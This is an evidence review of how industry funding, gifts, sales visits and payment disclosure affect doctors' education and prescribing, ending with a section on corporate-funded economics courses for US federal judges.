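| Subject | 2004 standards | 2020 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and content | Free of company "control" | Free of company "influence or involvement" |
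| Ties that teachers report | Relevant ties from the past 12 months | All ties to ineligible companies from the past 24 months |
| Ties of a spouse or partner | Reported if relevant | No longer reported |
| Marketing at live courses | None in the room immediately before, during or after | None in the room within 30 minutes before or after |
| Attendees' contact details | No specific rule | Shared with companies only if the attendee consents |
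| Disclosure to the audience | Teachers' relevant ties | Relevant ties, plus a statement that the provider has mitigated them |

None of these rules affects which courses a company chooses to fund, and that choice is one of the two possible explanations for the slant Bowman found. A company that receives ten applications can support the course whose topic and speakers suit it best, without ever contacting the speakers. The provider also knows it will have to apply again next year.

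### How accreditors check

ACCME (2020) bases its accreditation decision on a provider's own report about its programme, evidence from a selection of its courses, and an interview. In Minnesota, the state medical association (MMA) accredits local providers and asks for files on 15 selected activities. A successful provider keeps its accreditation for four years, or six if it earns a commendation. The average state-accredited provider in the US ran about 42 activities in 2025. At that rate, 15 files would cover about 9% of its activities over four years.

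Between reviews, accreditors depend largely on complaints. ACCME's *Policy Regarding Inquiries and Allegations of Noncompliance* (2021) sets out a separate procedure for concerns that arise outside the normal cycle, and ACCME can also demand evidence early. But it cannot pursue anonymous complaints, according to ACCME's *Register a Complaint*. This is a limitation because the people most likely to see a sponsor interfering work for the provider and may lose their jobs if they report it.

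Only 1% of the 150 accreditation decisions that ACCME itself made in 2025 ended in probation or loss of accreditation. Another 75% ended in ordinary accreditation, but 29% of those providers, about 33, had to submit a progress report. More than 80% of providers with progress reports or probation findings later return to full compliance. Teachers' ties to industry are the most common reason for these problems, but ACCME does not publish how many cases involved them. In the California Medical Association's *Compliance Corner* (2024), staff at California's accreditor also named the rule on teachers' ties as the one that providers break most often.

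A better estimate of how often individual courses break the rules comes from the opioid programme described below. Each year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audited a random sample of at least 10% of the programme's manufacturer-funded courses. Depending on the year, between 10% and 31% of the audited courses failed because they had not disclosed financial support or could not resolve a conflict of interest. Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019) reported these figures in JAMA Internal Medicine, using FDA documents obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The samples were small (the worst result was nine failures out of 29 courses), and the courses ran under the 2004 standards. Still, many courses failed even though they covered a dangerous class of drugs and their providers knew that a federal agency was watching.

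### Compliance is not the same as balance

*Independence from industry cannot be compromised*, a defence of the ACCME system, argued that "data suggest that this framework is working" to protect courses from commercial bias. The existing data mostly cover compliance or what attendees noticed. Compliance is useful because it shows that a provider controlled the grant and told its audience about it. But a provider can follow every procedure and still run a lecture that leaves out a drug's worst side effect. ACCME's standards require "fair and balanced" content, but checking for it takes someone who knows the field and has time to review the lecture.

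Attendees' opinions are limited as evidence because, as the previous section described, people rarely notice what a lecture omits. One newer study, *Diversity, inclusion, and bias in Continuing Medical Education activities*, analysed 5,284 evaluations from 210 accredited activities and found only ten comments about commercial or industry bias. Its questions covered bias of every kind, and most of the substantive comments were about a lack of diversity.

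Nobody appears to have compared the content of courses, or the prescribing of doctors who took them, before and after either the 2004 or the 2020 standards took effect. This is surprising, since Bowman's method would be cheap to repeat with funded and unfunded courses on the same subject. Accreditors already collect copies of some online and printed courses for their reviews.

The rules have probably achieved something. A sponsor's marketing department can no longer approve the slides, and a company can no longer fly doctors to a resort for an accredited symposium, which were some of the crudest ways to influence a course. But no one knows how much bias remains or whether doctors now prescribe any better.

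### Opioid courses with a federal outline

In 2012 the FDA tried a stronger firewall by writing the course outline itself. Long-acting opioids, such as extended-release oxycodone, were causing addiction and fatal overdoses, so the FDA required their manufacturers to run a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme for drugs whose risks need more than a warning on the label. The manufacturers gave grants to accredited education providers, which used the FDA's outline to design and teach voluntary courses for doctors on safe prescribing.

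According to ProgramBusiness' *FDA Failed to Ensure Safe Prescribing of Opioids, Documents Show*, a committee of pain experts advising the FDA voted 25 to 10 against the proposed design in 2010. Members suggested making the training compulsory and reworking the courses to reduce industry influence.

Attendance was poor. The FDA wanted 60% of about 320,000 prescribers to take a course within four years. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a review by the watchdog of the US health department, compared the manufacturers' figures with their targets:

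| Time since programme approval | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
| 48 months | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| 60 months | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

In the end, 27.6% of the prescribers the FDA had in mind were counted as having completed a course. Manufacturers blamed competition from other opioid courses and said that doctors could not tell which ones belonged to the programme. Heyward and colleagues found that many doctors also finished a course but were not counted because they did not take the test at the end. The manufacturers promised a publicity campaign after the second year but had not started it by the fifth.

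Apart from the disclosure failures, the courses followed the FDA's outline closely. The outline is the best feature of the design because it lets an auditor see at once if a course has left out a risk, which an attendee usually cannot do. However, an audit against the outline will not catch anything missing from the outline itself, and it does not measure whether a speaker made one company's drug sound better than another's.

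Doctors who had taken a course knew slightly more than those who had not. They scored 84.6% against 79.7% in a survey after three years, and 85.0% against 80.0% a year later. Only 631 of more than 20,000 invited doctors completed the later survey, and those who had chosen to take a course may have known more beforehand. But about a third of the comparison group said they had also taken one of the programme's courses. If they were right, the comparison understated what the courses taught.

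The programme's effect on patients is unknown. Prescribing of these opioids and some of the harms from them fell during the programme, but both had started falling earlier, and states and other federal agencies were also acting against opioid misuse. The FDA asked the manufacturers to compare changes in prescribing between doctors who took the training and doctors who did not, but they had not done so by the 60-month report in 2017.

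The manufacturers thus paid for the courses and produced most of the evidence on whether they worked. Heyward and colleagues noted that earlier, more favourable evaluations were also industry-funded and relied on what doctors said about their own practice. The FDA took more than a year to respond to the manufacturers' 36-month report. The next report arrived five weeks after that response and used the same inadequate methods.

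In 2018 the FDA extended the programme to fast-acting opioids and changed its goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers. That made success easier to measure, but the HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that educating prescribers does not necessarily reduce misuse. It recommended making the training compulsory. The FDA refused, arguing that the enforcement system this required could make the drugs harder for patients to get. Congress later required health professionals registered to prescribe controlled drugs to complete training on treating patients with opioid or other substance use disorders, under a 2023 law described in *Opioid deprescribing*.

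The course firewall also did not cover the manufacturers' other activities. Some companies marketed opioids deceptively, and the inspector general thought this could have undermined what the courses taught doctors about risk.

A separate programme for fast-acting fentanyl, an opioid 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, required prescribers to retrain every two years, patients to sign a form about the risks, and pharmacies to be certified before they could supply the drugs. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* followed prescribing in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. After the programme started, total prescribing fell temporarily. The share going to patients with no known tolerance to opioids, for whom the drugs can be fatal, fell and stayed lower. The study could not separate the effect of the training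 from that of the other restrictions.

Even so, manufacturers' data from 2016 suggested that between 35% and 55% of patients who received these drugs were not tolerant to opioids. In an earlier survey, only 59% of prescribers had correctly identified the drugs' approved use, sudden severe pain in cancer patients. The FDA's reviewer could not tell whether the other prescribers did not know the approved use or knew it and prescribed the drugs for other pain anyway. More training might help prescribers who did not know, but it probably would not change what the others did.

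### How Philip Morris came to fund courses on smoking

In the opioid programme, a regulator at least decided what doctors should learn. Medscape, a medical news site that also provides online courses, had no regulator's outline to follow when it accepted a grant from Philip Morris International, one of the world's largest cigarette makers. Health Policy Watch's *Medscape Scraps Million Dollar Deal With Tobacco Giant After Outcry* put the deal at $3 million. In February and March 2024, Medscape released five accredited courses for health professionals on helping patients stop smoking.

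ILCN's *Big Tobacco Targets Medical Education* lists one course titled *Nicotine Misperceptions: What Does the Evidence Say?* The subject suited the sponsor, which had moved into e-cigarettes and smokeless products as tobacco sales declined. A course that corrected doctors' mistaken beliefs about nicotine could be completely accurate and still help sell those products, especially if doctors heard less about other ways to quit.

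ACCME's rules on commercial support probably did not apply to the grant. They cover money from ineligible companies, whose main business is healthcare products used by or on patients, which cigarettes are not. On a plain reading, the rules would have applied to a nicotine patch maker funding a course on smoking, but not to a cigarette company. Medscape still had to keep the content fair and balanced, because that standard applies to every accredited course.

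Even if this gap had been closed and Philip Morris had counted as an ineligible company, the standards would still have let Medscape take its money, provided that Medscape controlled the courses and disclosed the grant. Companies routinely pay for courses about their own products under these standards. Robert Jackler of Stanford University argued in a JAMA commentary, covered in AuntMinnie's *JAMA editorial critiques tobacco industry CME funding*, that tobacco companies' conflicts of interest were "inherently unresolvable". He urged providers to refuse their money.

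Journalists at The BMJ and The Examination exposed the arrangement, and doctors and academics protested. Medscape then removed the courses permanently, admitted its "misjudgment" in a letter to complainants and promised not to accept tobacco money again, according to BMJ Group's *Medscape removes education courses for doctors funded by tobacco giant*. By June 12 WHO (2024) had welcomed the decision and backed calls for certification bodies to prevent such partnerships. The courses were available for about four months at most, so an accreditor that reviews a provider every four or six years could easily have failed to notice them until long after thousands of doctors had taken them.

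### Schools that refused the money

Some institutions avoid these problems by refusing all commercial support. In June 2010, the University of Michigan Medical School announced that it would stop taking drug and device makers' money for postgraduate courses from January 2011. It was the first American medical school to do so, according to The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2010), which summarized a New York Times report. Paul Lichter, director of the university's eye centre, told the Times that "this can be done", as his centre had given up such funding decades earlier.

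The dean, James Woolliscroft, told The Michigan Daily (2010) that the school had looked at research on the psychological effects of company-funded education and on how marketers build relationships. He wanted to avoid "even a perception of bias". Rafael Fonseca of the Mayo Clinic, who taught 20 to 30 courses a year, defended the existing system, saying the courses kept doctors up to date.

The school had about $1 million a year at stake. *Recent Study Shows No Bias in Commercially Supported CME Activities*, a post from an industry group that opposed the ban, reported that the university had produced 499 activities in the previous year and expected the number to fall "somewhat". The funding averaged about $2,000 per activity, although it probably went mostly to a few large courses. No follow-up seems to have been published on how many courses the school lost, what it charged for the rest or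 whether its doctors went to sponsored courses elsewhere. Michigan's decision shows that a large medical school can adopt such a ban, but there is no evidence on whether the ban changed what doctors learned or prescribed.

Few schools followed at the time. Physicians Practice's *Trendspotter* described refusals as rare and named only the University of Wisconsin alongside Michigan. But many providers now operate without company grants, whether or not they have a policy against them, and about 70% of accredited providers reported no commercial support in 2025. Many are hospitals and local health systems, which can run a weekly lecture for their own staff at little cost. A national society that flies in speakers for a large conference would find it harder to go without grants.

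*Roles and Responsibilities in the Provision of Accredited Continuing Medical Education* describes some systems in other countries that also restrict who may run courses. They accept only providers aligned with a recognized medical specialty, or non-profit organizations that answer to their physician members. Such a rule would exclude a commercial publisher like Medscape, which ACCME's standards allow. But it would not necessarily keep out company money, since a non-profit medical society can also accept a company's grant. Denying credit to every sponsored course would go further, because a company could still pay for a course but could not offer doctors the credits they need to keep their licences.

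## Limits on company contact with doctors compared with disclosure of payments

Accreditation rules apply only to courses, and drug companies do much of their selling elsewhere. Sales representatives visit doctors at work to talk about their company's drugs, which the industry calls detailing, and often bring lunch or free samples. Many hospitals and medical schools have limited these visits and gifts. Several state legislatures, and later Congress, instead required companies to disclose what they pay doctors.

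Limits on company contact with doctors are meant to prevent influence, while disclosure rules depend on someone reacting to the information, such as a patient who asks more questions or a doctor who turns down a payment she would not want published. Researchers have compared prescribing before and after both kinds of rule.

### Residents who saw less of sales representatives

In 1992, McMaster University in Ontario restricted contact between drug company representatives and its internal medicine residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The University of Toronto had no such policy. McCormick and colleagues (2001) surveyed doctors some years after they had finished training: 157 from Toronto, 17 from McMaster who had trained before the policy, and 25 from McMaster who had trained under it.

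McMaster doctors who trained under the policy were less likely than Toronto's to consider information from representatives useful. The odds ratio was 0.44, so if 50 out of 100 Toronto doctors found it useful, about 31 out of 100 of the McMaster doctors would. They also scored slightly lower on a measure of contact with companies that included sponsored events, gifts and consulting fees. Yet all three groups were equally likely to meet representatives in their offices, and 88% did. The policy may have taught McMaster's doctors to believe less of what representatives told them, though not to avoid them. AI evaluators also have to deal with vendors, so this wariness would probably be more useful to them than avoidance.

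McMaster's own earlier residents are the better comparison because Toronto and McMaster differ in many ways besides this policy. The difference from those earlier residents was about as large (an odds ratio of 0.39), but it could be due to chance, since the two groups included only 42 doctors and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 1.22.

An earlier American survey, *Encounters with pharmaceutical sales representatives among practicing internists* (Ferguson, Rhim and colleagues, 1999), also found that doctors whose residency had limited representatives' access were about as likely as others to meet representatives later and to accept samples. The 346 doctors who answered were 40% of those contacted, and 83% of them had met a representative in the previous year. Being busy made more difference, as busy doctors were much less likely to refuse all visits.

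### Gift rules for students and residents

Neither survey looked at prescribing. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) examined prescribing by graduates of 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug and device companies by 2004. The study compared doctors who graduated under their school's policy, in 2003 or 2004, with doctors who graduated from the same schools two years before the policy began. To allow for other differences between older and younger doctors, it made the same comparison at 20 schools that did not restrict gifts until 2008.

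King and colleagues measured how often these doctors chose each of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs over older ones of the same class in 2008 and 2009. None of the three was a breakthrough. The table gives the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, for doctors who had studied under a policy. A ratio below 1 means that they prescribed the new drug less.

| New drug | All 14 schools | 9 schools with a policy by 2002 | 11 schools with clear money limits |
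|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine (stimulant) | 0.44 (0.22 to 0.88) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.51) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.88) |
| Paliperidone (antipsychotic) | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.85) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.96) | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| Desvenlafaxine (antidepressant) | 1.54 (0.79 to 3.03) | 0.82 (0.35 to 1.92) | 1.00 (0.47 to 2.12) |

Doctors who had studied under a gift policy prescribed less of the first two drugs, but the policy had no clear effect on the third. The effect on the stimulant was larger at schools where students had spent at least half their degree under the policy, as one would expect if the policy was responsible.

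The size of the effects is less certain. Lisdexamfetamine made up 5.9% of stimulant prescriptions among doctors who had studied under a policy and 7.4% among earlier graduates of their schools. At the comparison schools, it made up 9.1% for later graduates and 8.3% for earlier ones. These percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.71, a much weaker effect than the adjusted ratio of 0.44. The difference comes from statistical adjustments, for example for doctors' specialties and how patients paid. For paliperidone, the raw and adjusted results agree, but only 102 doctors in the sample prescribed it.

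Many of the schools had adopted their policies because of state laws or military rules, so the results are less likely to simply reflect schools that were already sceptical of drug companies. But King and colleagues could not separate the effect of the gift rule from that of any lessons about drug marketing that came with it. They also pointed out that doctors trained this way might be slower to adopt a new drug that really was better.

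Strict policies during residency had a similar effect. *Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing* (Epstein, Asch and Barry, 2013) describes a study of 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 residency programmes, who wrote about 900,000 new antidepressant prescriptions in 2009. About half had finished training in 2001, before the programmes adopted conflict-of-interest policies, and the rest in 2008. The researchers sorted the policies into three levels of strictness, based on ten areas, including gifts, sales visits, speaking fees and CME.

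At every level of policy strictness, the younger psychiatrists prescribed the two most heavily promoted antidepressants less than the older ones did. Epstein and colleagues reported that this gap was 4.3 percentage points larger at the strictest programmes than at the least strict ones (confidence interval 1.6 to 7.0), and 3.6 points larger than at moderately strict ones. The gap at moderately strict programmes was therefore only about 0.7 points larger than at the least strict ones, so a compromise policy may achieve very little. The younger psychiatrists were in their first year of practice, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasted.

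### Teaching hospitals that limited sales visits

The largest study looked at doctors who had already finished their training. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) examined 19 academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools) in five states. All 19 centres had introduced limits on detailing. The study compared 2,126 of their doctors with 24,593 similar doctors who worked under no such limits, using 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes between 2006 and 2012.

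Before the limits, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Larkin and colleagues estimated that the limits reduced this share by 1.67 percentage points. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts one change from another. In the table below, the 19.3% and the final 1.67 points are real, but the other numbers are made up to show the calculation.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
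|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors under the limits | 19.30% | 17.13% | −2.17 points |
| Similar doctors without limits | 19.30% | 18.80% | −0.50 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.67 points |

The limits probably caused only part of the 2.17-point drop in the first row. Promoted drugs also lost half a point among doctors under no limits, perhaps because of a new generic, so they would probably have lost that half point anyway. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no hospital had introduced limits. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable when the groups are similar and the hospitals acted at different times, as these did.

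A drop of 1.67 percentage points from a 19.3% share is a relative decline of 8.7%. Out of 1,000 prescriptions in a class, a typical promoted drug would fall from 193 to about 176. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "8.7%" could easily think that the drug's share had fallen to about 10%. The confidence interval for the absolute effect is narrow, at 1.18 to 2.18 points. Drugs that companies did not promote gained 0.84 points on average.

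These limits were fairly mild. Rea (2017) reports in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* that no centre barred representatives completely, and that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Larkin told Rea that gifts might therefore matter in their own right, since representatives could still come and talk about their drugs. Earlier research on gifts supports this. Of the nine studies of free gifts that Brax and colleagues found, five linked gifts to more prescribing, worse prescribing or higher costs, and three others found such a link for only some types of gift.

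The limits did not work everywhere, however. Larkin and colleagues found no significant effect on diabetes drugs or antipsychotics, and prescribing changed significantly at only nine of the 19 centres. It changed at eight of the 11 centres that had restricted gifts, restricted access to their buildings and set up a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight that lacked at least one of these measures. Centre size could explain part of this difference, since a real change at a centre with few doctors may not reach statistical significance.

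Enforcement probably matters too. Stanford University was an early adopter, but ProPublica's *With Drug Reps Kept At Bay, Doctors Prescribe More Judiciously* listed it among the centres without a significant change. ProPublica had reported in 2010 that Stanford was not enforcing its rules. Some staff may not know the rules. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's policy.

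A second study found a similar result for antipsychotics. *Antipsychotic prescribing* (Anderson, Huskamp and colleagues, 2015) followed 2,464 psychiatrists at 101 academic medical centres and 11,201 elsewhere from 2008 to 2011. It compared centres that complied with at least seven of nine recommended policies with centres that never did. Strict policies were associated with slightly less prescribing of heavily promoted antipsychotics, with an odds ratio of 0.95. That would reduce a drug group's share from 64% to about 63%. But prescribing of new and reformulated antipsychotics rose more at the strict centres.

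King and colleagues did find an effect on the prescribing of an antipsychotic among doctors who had been subject to gift rules as students. Limits may work better on people who are still learning than on those with settled habits, which would be a good reason to apply them to training. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

*Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (2026), a review of research on sales visits, describes Larkin's result as showing "a direct causal link", but Larkin told Rea that the study could not definitively prove one. According to the review, companies increasingly combine visits with digital contact. A rule about who may enter a hospital would not stop the digital contact.

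### When telling people about a conflict backfires

The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Some students acted as estimators and judged how much money was in six jars of coins. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, and earned more if they were accurate. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting an amount to the estimators.

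Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who were told about the incentive discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, so on average they did worse than estimators who were not told.

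Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount her advice can exaggerate it to compensate, as a seller may raise the asking price before haggling. Disclosure also seems to give people moral permission to be biased, because the listener has been warned. Don Moore concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves".

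Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to do what the adviser wanted. Suppose an instructor tells a class of evaluators that her company hopes they will adopt its testing software. They now have a reason to doubt her recommendation, but turning it down also feels like a small snub to her. In the experiments, the pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

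A follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people were better at discounting biased advice when they could see unbiased advice beside it. A course applying this finding would give trainees an independent account of the product along with the vendor's, which would take more work than disclosing the funding on the first slide.

The advisers in these experiments could not refuse the conflict of interest. In later experiments, published in 2014 as *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. So disclosure might help by changing which payments people accept, even if it does little for anyone who hears about the payments afterwards.

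Reputation might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps people receiving advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who lectures for a drug company usually believes what she says, and the audience cannot tell from a disclosure how biased her judgment is, if at all.

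### What happened when payments became public

Massachusetts made drug companies report their larger payments to doctors from July 2009. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared the state's doctors with doctors in four other states, 5,730 in all. Chao and Larkin counted prescriptions for 262 drugs over the two years before the law and the two years after it. Massachusetts doctors cut back on brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states, and most of the reduction came from doctors who had prescribed a lot of them before.

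The size of the reduction depends heavily on how it is calculated. The study's appendix, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure*, puts it at 20% in the main model, but the averages for the 81 drugs with data for all four years suggest less. In Massachusetts, prescriptions for each brand-name drug fell from 1.01 to 0.94 per doctor per month, while in the other states they rose from 0.85 to 0.91. The difference between these changes is 0.13, or about 12% of what Massachusetts doctors would have prescribed if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Models that used logarithms, which give less weight to the heaviest prescribers, produced a much smaller effect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, describing an earlier version of the analysis, gave a figure of about 4% and reported no change among the best-paid doctors.

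Chao and Larkin's most useful finding is that prescribing began to change before the state published any payments, so patients and hospital managers could not have been reacting to the data. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed which payments they took and what they prescribed to avoid looking biased. That fits Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, in which advisers avoided conflicts of interest they would have had to disclose.

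However, the Massachusetts rules that required disclosure also banned many gifts and restricted the meals that companies could buy for doctors. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from these limits rather than from disclosure.

The same problem affects a second study of the Massachusetts law, *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020), which used insurance claims to compare doctors in counties on either side of the state border. INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020) gives the reductions in brand-name prescriptions as 46% to 54% for statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), 50% to 56% for antidepressants and 31% to 32% for antipsychotics.

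These effects are surprisingly large for a reporting law, and prescriptions for generics also fell by 25% to 33%. Makers of generics do not usually pay doctors, so Guo and colleagues suggested that doctors had become more careful about overdiagnosis in general. Alternatively, something unrelated to the law may have reduced prescribing on the Massachusetts side. If it cut all prescriptions by 30%, 70 of every 100 brand-name prescriptions would have remained without the law. If 50 actually remained, the law would account for the fall from 70 to 50, a drop of 29% rather than 50%.

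Older state disclosure laws had little effect. Maine and West Virginia introduced theirs in 2004, and researchers compared each state with two similar ones, looking at statins and a common type of antidepressant. HealthExec's *AIM* reported a negligible effect in Maine, with a reduction of less than one percentage point for brand-name statins.

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act extended disclosure to the whole country in 2013. Companies now report payments to a public database called Open Payments, where anyone can look up a doctor by name. The federal law does not limit gifts, so it is a better test of disclosure than the Massachusetts law. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act* compared border counties in New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island with neighbouring counties in Massachusetts and Vermont. New prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by 7%,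 and by 15% among the third of doctors whose drug spending had been highest. Generic prescribing hardly changed. This is probably the best field evidence that disclosure alone can affect doctors, although it covers only one type of drug.

Drug companies still paid American doctors $3.6 billion in 2019, according to *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021). In an earlier version of that study, Guo and colleagues found that the heaviest prescribers, whom a company would most want to keep, continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure.

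All of these results concern doctors' behaviour and do not show that patients used the information or that their health improved. A patient who learns that her doctor takes money from a statin maker still has to decide whether she needs the statin, and a second opinion takes time and money and may offend the doctor. The fall in generic prescriptions in Massachusetts could even have harmed patients, if some of those who stopped getting a cheap statin needed one.

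### Limits and disclosure in the same data

Chao and Larkin's appendix estimates the effects of the Massachusetts law and of hospitals' own marketing policies together in one model. The law reduced brand-name prescriptions by 0.129 per doctor per drug per month, and the hospital policies by 0.035. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that disclosure was almost four times as effective as limits.

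There are good reasons to doubt this result. The Massachusetts law included limits of its own, and the effects of anything else that changed in the state in 2009 would be counted as effects of the law. The four Massachusetts centres in the study also adopted their own policies between July 2008 and August 2010, so it is hard to tell from the data what either measure would have done alone.

A study by King and Bearman (2017) followed the uptake of two newly marketed psychiatric drugs among more than 200,000 doctors who worked under different rules. Restrictions on gifts reduced uptake more than disclosure of payments did, according to *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review that rated the study as high quality.

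The case for limits is somewhat stronger, because researchers have found effects among students, residents and practising doctors, in many places and at different times. But the evidence does not show that only limits work. The 7% drop in the number of prescriptions after the federal disclosure law is close to the 8.7% drop in market share that Larkin and colleagues found for limits on detailing, although the two measures are different.

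The kind of disclosure also matters a great deal. Open Payments is a permanent public record that names doctors, and a doctor can keep her entry short by refusing money. A slide at the start of a lecture tells a small audience about a tie the speaker already has. The slide is much closer to the coin-jar experiment, so the encouraging results from public databases are weak support for relying on disclosure in a classroom.

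### Visits from educators with nothing to sell

Limiting contact with representatives also keeps doctors from getting any useful information they bring. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a study in which news of a new drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties. But Chao and Larkin found that the Massachusetts law affected new drugs less than older ones. If meals and payments mainly helped doctors learn about unfamiliar drugs, the law should have affected new drugs more.

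In the early 1980s, Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai tried to keep the useful part of a drug company's sales visit but replace the salesperson. Their approach came to be called academic detailing. A trained educator, often a pharmacist, visits doctors at work and talks with them about what they prescribe and why. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (2025) explains that the content comes only from non-commercial sources and expert reviews of the research, although the technique is borrowed from drug companies. A government or another body with nothing to sell can pay for the visits.

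Avorn and Soumerai tested the idea on overprescribed drugs in a randomized trial of 435 doctors, published in 1983. Doctors offered visits from a pharmacist reduced their prescribing of these drugs by 14% compared with a control group, while doctors who were only mailed printed material did not change. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* adds that doctors who had more follow-up visits changed more.

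Many later trials have had similar, if modest, results. O'Brien and colleagues combined them in a 2007 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The median improvement in prescribing was 4.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.0 and 6.5 points. The median can't be compared directly with Larkin's 1.67 points, because the visits targeted specific prescribing problems. But the trials are a better kind of evidence, because they assigned doctors to visits at random.

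Simpler information can also help. *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics* describes a study of 35,000 doctors in which a colour-coded guide to the drugs that patients' insurers preferred raised generic prescribing by 3.3 percentage points.

Academic detailing shows that independent teachers can use a vendor's methods effectively, but it depends on information available outside the company. A pharmacist can prepare for a visit by reading published trials of a drug and its competitors. Much of the equivalent information about an AI model stays with its developer, so an independent teacher of evaluators would need a right to see it, as well as a salary paid by someone other than the developer.

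## Donor-funded economics courses for judges and competition officials

Federal judges in the United States hear cases about pollution, mergers and wages whether or not they have studied economics. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began teaching them economics at a beach hotel in Florida, with money from companies that were often parties to federal lawsuits. His course taught a way of thinking about law and did not promote a product. Researchers have looked for its effects in the judges' later rulings, much as others have checked doctors' prescriptions for a sponsor's drug.

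Almost half of all federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1999, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), an article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics. A long manuscript of the article (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) contains the history of the course and the detailed results.

### The Manne programme

Manne was an early leader of law and economics, a school of thought that evaluates legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. His Economics Institute for Federal Judges was a course run by the Law and Economics Center, which opened at the University of Miami in 1974 and is now at George Mason University in Virginia. The center held the course once or twice a year until 1998.

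To raise money, Manne wrote to eleven major corporations and stressed what the course would teach about antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Within weeks ten of them had each sent $10,000, and the eleventh soon did the same. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* describes a Washington Post report that the Center had 105 corporate donors by 1980, including Exxon, Ford, IBM and Pfizer. The Post noted that these companies almost always had a case before some federal judge. Most of the judges it quoted had not known about the corporate money and said it would not affect their decisions.

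The Center paid for the judges' stay and invited their families, but classes ran six days a week, starting at 9 a.m. and sometimes ending after 10 p.m. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended two of Manne's seminars, wrote that "the instruction was far more intense than the Florida sun".

Manne hired famous economists from both the left and the right, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, but they did not get equal chances to discuss policy. George Priest, a Yale law professor who often taught in the course, recalled that Manne kept the liberals to safe subjects: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." A former director said that Samuelson usually talked about personal investing. Orley Ashenfelter showed how to predict wine quality from the weather and then held a tasting.

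Conservative teachers were freer to draw political lessons. In 1979 Fortune magazine quoted one of them, Armen Alchian, asking the judges to imagine a capsule that, when crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he would refuse to crush it because rents in poor black neighbourhoods would go up by $20 a month. The example rests on sound economics, since people do pay more to live where the air is clean, but a judge who remembered only the rent would miss that the tenants would also breathe cleaner air.

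### Comparing judges before and after the course

Ash and colleagues used about 200,000 federal appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts from 1992 to 2003. They took attendees' names from a history by a former director, and most of the dates from annual reports obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

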